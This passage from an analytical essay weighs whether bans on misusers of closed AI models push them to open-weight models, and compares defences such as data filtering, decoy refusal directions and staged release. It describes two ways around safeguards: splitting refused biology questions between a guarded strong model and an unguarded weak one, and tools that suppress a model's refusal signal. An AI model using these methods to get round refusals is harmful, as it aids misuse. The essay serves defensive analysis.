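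There is little direct evidence that people move to open-weight models after a block. The best-documented move is Zhipu's switch away from Fable, but Zhipu switched to other closed models. After its ban, the biology platform in Anthropic's September report sent requests to models that Anthropic describes only as more permissive. Garcia and colleagues counted programs and could not tell whether the people who wrote or used them had ever lost access to a closed model.

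One kind of misuse, the production of synthetic child sexual abuse material, has clearly concentrated on open models. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for producing it. Some offenders may have turned to them after a closed service refused. Others may have assumed that it would refuse and never tried. Safeguards would have influenced this second group's choice too, but a study that follows blocked users would miss that group.

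A model on someone's own computer leaves even less for researchers to measure than a fringe website does. The Nielsen panels that tracked Parler's users could record visits to other sites. Similar software could record that someone had downloaded a model, but not what they asked it afterwards.

Hugging Face's download records could still help show whether blocked users move to uncensored models. In June 2026, Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all users on the same day, for reasons unrelated to what most of them were doing. If downloads of uncensored models rose more than downloads of ordinary open models over the following weeks, that would suggest some of those users wanted a model without refusals. But the two suspended models had been released recently and most of their users were honest, so the effect could be too small to see.

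### Using a weak model and a strong one together

A misuser can use both kinds of model together. Brown and colleagues studied people who run a weak model without safeguards on their own computer and use a strong, guarded one online. They ask the strong model only questions that look harmless, then use the weak one for the parts that would provoke a refusal and to put the answers together.

The researchers built a test of 50 multiple-choice biology questions that strong models tend to refuse and weak models tend to get wrong. OpenAI's GPT-5 answered about 1% of them correctly when asked directly. Using it together with a weak model produced the right answer to about half. Lucky guesses explain part of that result, and the researchers kept only about 1% of the questions they generated, so the test gives little evidence of how often the method helps with misuse in general. It shows that a guarded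 model can contribute to a task it would refuse.

In such a case, the displacement is only partial. As with the biology platform, openly harmful requests disappear from the provider's records, but the same person keeps using the service. The open-weight substitute is also more useful than its test scores suggest, because the provider's stronger model makes up for some of its weaknesses.

A partial move gives the provider another chance to catch the user. Brown and colleagues recommend judging a customer's requests together over time, since any one of them may look innocent, and their early results were promising. But the provider has to know that the requests come from the same customer, so a user can evade this defence the same way as a ban, by using several cheap accounts.

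### How much harm would be left

The estimate of the remaining harm share, R = r + m·a·h, depends heavily on the missing evidence. Suppose a provider bans a group of misusers and 10% of them return (r = 0.1). Another 70% move to open-weight models (m = 0.7), where they are as active as before (a = 1), and the rest give up. If each act with the open model does 90% as much harm as before (h = 0.9), R is 0.1 + 0.7 × 1 × 0.9 = 0.73. If it does only 30% as much (h = 0.3), R is 0.1 + 0.7 × 1 × 0.3 = 0.31.

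All of these inputs are invented. After forum bans, the estimated share of members who moved to Voat ranged from 19% to 73%, so the table also shows the result if only 20% of misusers move.

| Share who move (m) | Open model 30% as harmful | Open model 90% as harmful |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | R = 0.16 | R = 0.28 |
| 70% | R = 0.31 | R = 0.73 |

The provider would see harm on its own service fall by 90% in all four cases. Tests of open models help narrow down h for a particular task, but nobody has measured m. Anyone who says open models make bans pointless is assuming the bottom right cell is correct.

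Harm could even rise, because people might become more active on a private computer, where nobody monitors or limits their use of an open model. With m = 0.7 and h = 0.9, R passes 1 once they are about 43% more active than before. The cost of hardware tends to reduce activity, at least for the largest models.

The quality of the substitute also changes over time. Suppose open models catch up with the blocked model over six months, and h rises steadily from 0.3 to 0.9. R then rises from 0.31 to 0.73, averaging 0.52. By then, however, the provider will probably have a stronger model that the banned users can't use either, so the ban still leaves them able to do less than they could with access to it.

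### Making open models harder to misuse

A provider can't patch a copy that someone has already downloaded, so most protection has to be in place before release. One approach is to leave dangerous material out of the training data. Tse and colleagues consider this among the most durable defences, because nobody can restore a capability that the model never learned. They cite studies in which models trained on filtered data resisted harmful retraining far better than models that developers had tried to fix afterwards, with no loss of performance on unrelated tasks.

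Casper and colleagues describe more mixed results. Filtering has substantially reduced what models know about biological threats, but one attempt to apply it to OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss was ineffective. Filtering seems to work better for whole fields of science than for narrow topics or for traits such as rudeness. A user can also supply the missing information, for instance by letting the model search documents. Casper and colleagues leave open whether filtering can work for hacking, which draws on much of the same knowledge as defending computers.

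Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training data of this leading model. That lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, doubling its failure rate. The filtered model is still far better at hacking than its predecessor, which scored 33%, and it matched Mythos 5 in the British tests. Much of its hacking skill probably comes from general programming ability, which Moonshot did not want to remove. Filtering is more promising for biology, where a developer can leave out a lot of specialised material without making the model worse at everyday work.

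Developers can also try to make refusals harder to remove. Tools like Heretic look for the internal signal that makes a model refuse and suppress it. *Decoy Direction Optimization* (Muhamed, Diab and Smith, 2026) describes a defence that plants a false signal so that these tools suppress the wrong one. On one Meta model, this cut Heretic's success rate from 88.7% to 18%, and running the method takes about two minutes on a single chip. But an attacker who adapted to the defence succeeded 65% of the time, and the researchers did not test it against retraining.

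Once one person removes an open-weight model's refusals, they can upload the result for anyone to download, including people who tried and failed. Jailbreaks spread in the same way, but a provider can patch them once they become public. Built-in safeguards therefore delay the first uncensored copy but do much less to slow its spread, unless hosting sites delete copies quickly.

Tse and colleagues regard hosting sites as one of the main places where anyone can still control access to a model after release. They want developers to judge an open model before release by what it could do with its safeguards removed, and to delay or restrict it if that is too dangerous. They work for Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, and for Z.AI, the developer that released GLM-5.3 in stages. Selected security partners tested the model first, then customers could use it online, and Z.AI released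 the weights last. This gave defenders some time to prepare, but it didn't stop people from later uploading versions with the refusals removed.

### The case against restriction

In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026) argues that restricting open models could make the world less safe. Most countries lack the hardware to train advanced models, so without open ones they would have to depend on a few American and Chinese companies. If governments block access without offering a supervised alternative, Gomes expects people to turn to smuggled chips, unapproved tools and providers abroad, where oversight is weaker.

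The evidence for this displacement argument is indirect. Gomes cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips, and a survey in which 69% of organisations suspected or knew that staff were using forbidden AI tools. The smuggling shows that some buyers got around export controls, but not how many the controls stopped. The survey concerns office workers using popular chatbots that their organisations had banned. We can infer little from either about what a malware author would do if the best open models disappeared.

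Open models also help people who defend computers. *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現* (何, 2026), a Chinese-language summary of Stokel-Walker's article, reports that Woodward considers unrestricted models useful to security professionals who investigate flaws. Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, thinks the benefits of removing safeguards don't outweigh the risks. Andrew Arditi, whose research helped explain how refusals work, wants people to be able to customise a model without removing nearly all its protections. Such a compromise could satisfy many researchers, but it wouldn't remove the uncensored copies already in circulation.

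Gomes proposes supervising the hardware, using AI chips that can prove what they are running and an international body somewhat like the one that inspects nuclear sites. This might work for a model the size of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which needs a rack of specialised chips. It would do little about small models on laptops, or about chips already in use that lack these features.

The argument is more convincing against restrictions that only one country or company adopts. Mozilla reports that Washington debated a ban on open-weight models in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. An American ban would not have bound Moonshot or Zhipu, whose models lead the open field. Similarly, if Moonshot alone had held back Kimi K3.1 Pro, misusers would have turned to the next best open model, which on December 3 was Amazon's Ergo or a better one. Raschka puts Ergo 177 days behind the closed models and Kimi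 93 days behind, so holding back Kimi would have added at most 84 days to the lag.

An 84-day delay could help against hacking, because software companies can use the time to find and fix flaws before attackers have the same tools. It helps much less against scams or propaganda, which older models can already write.
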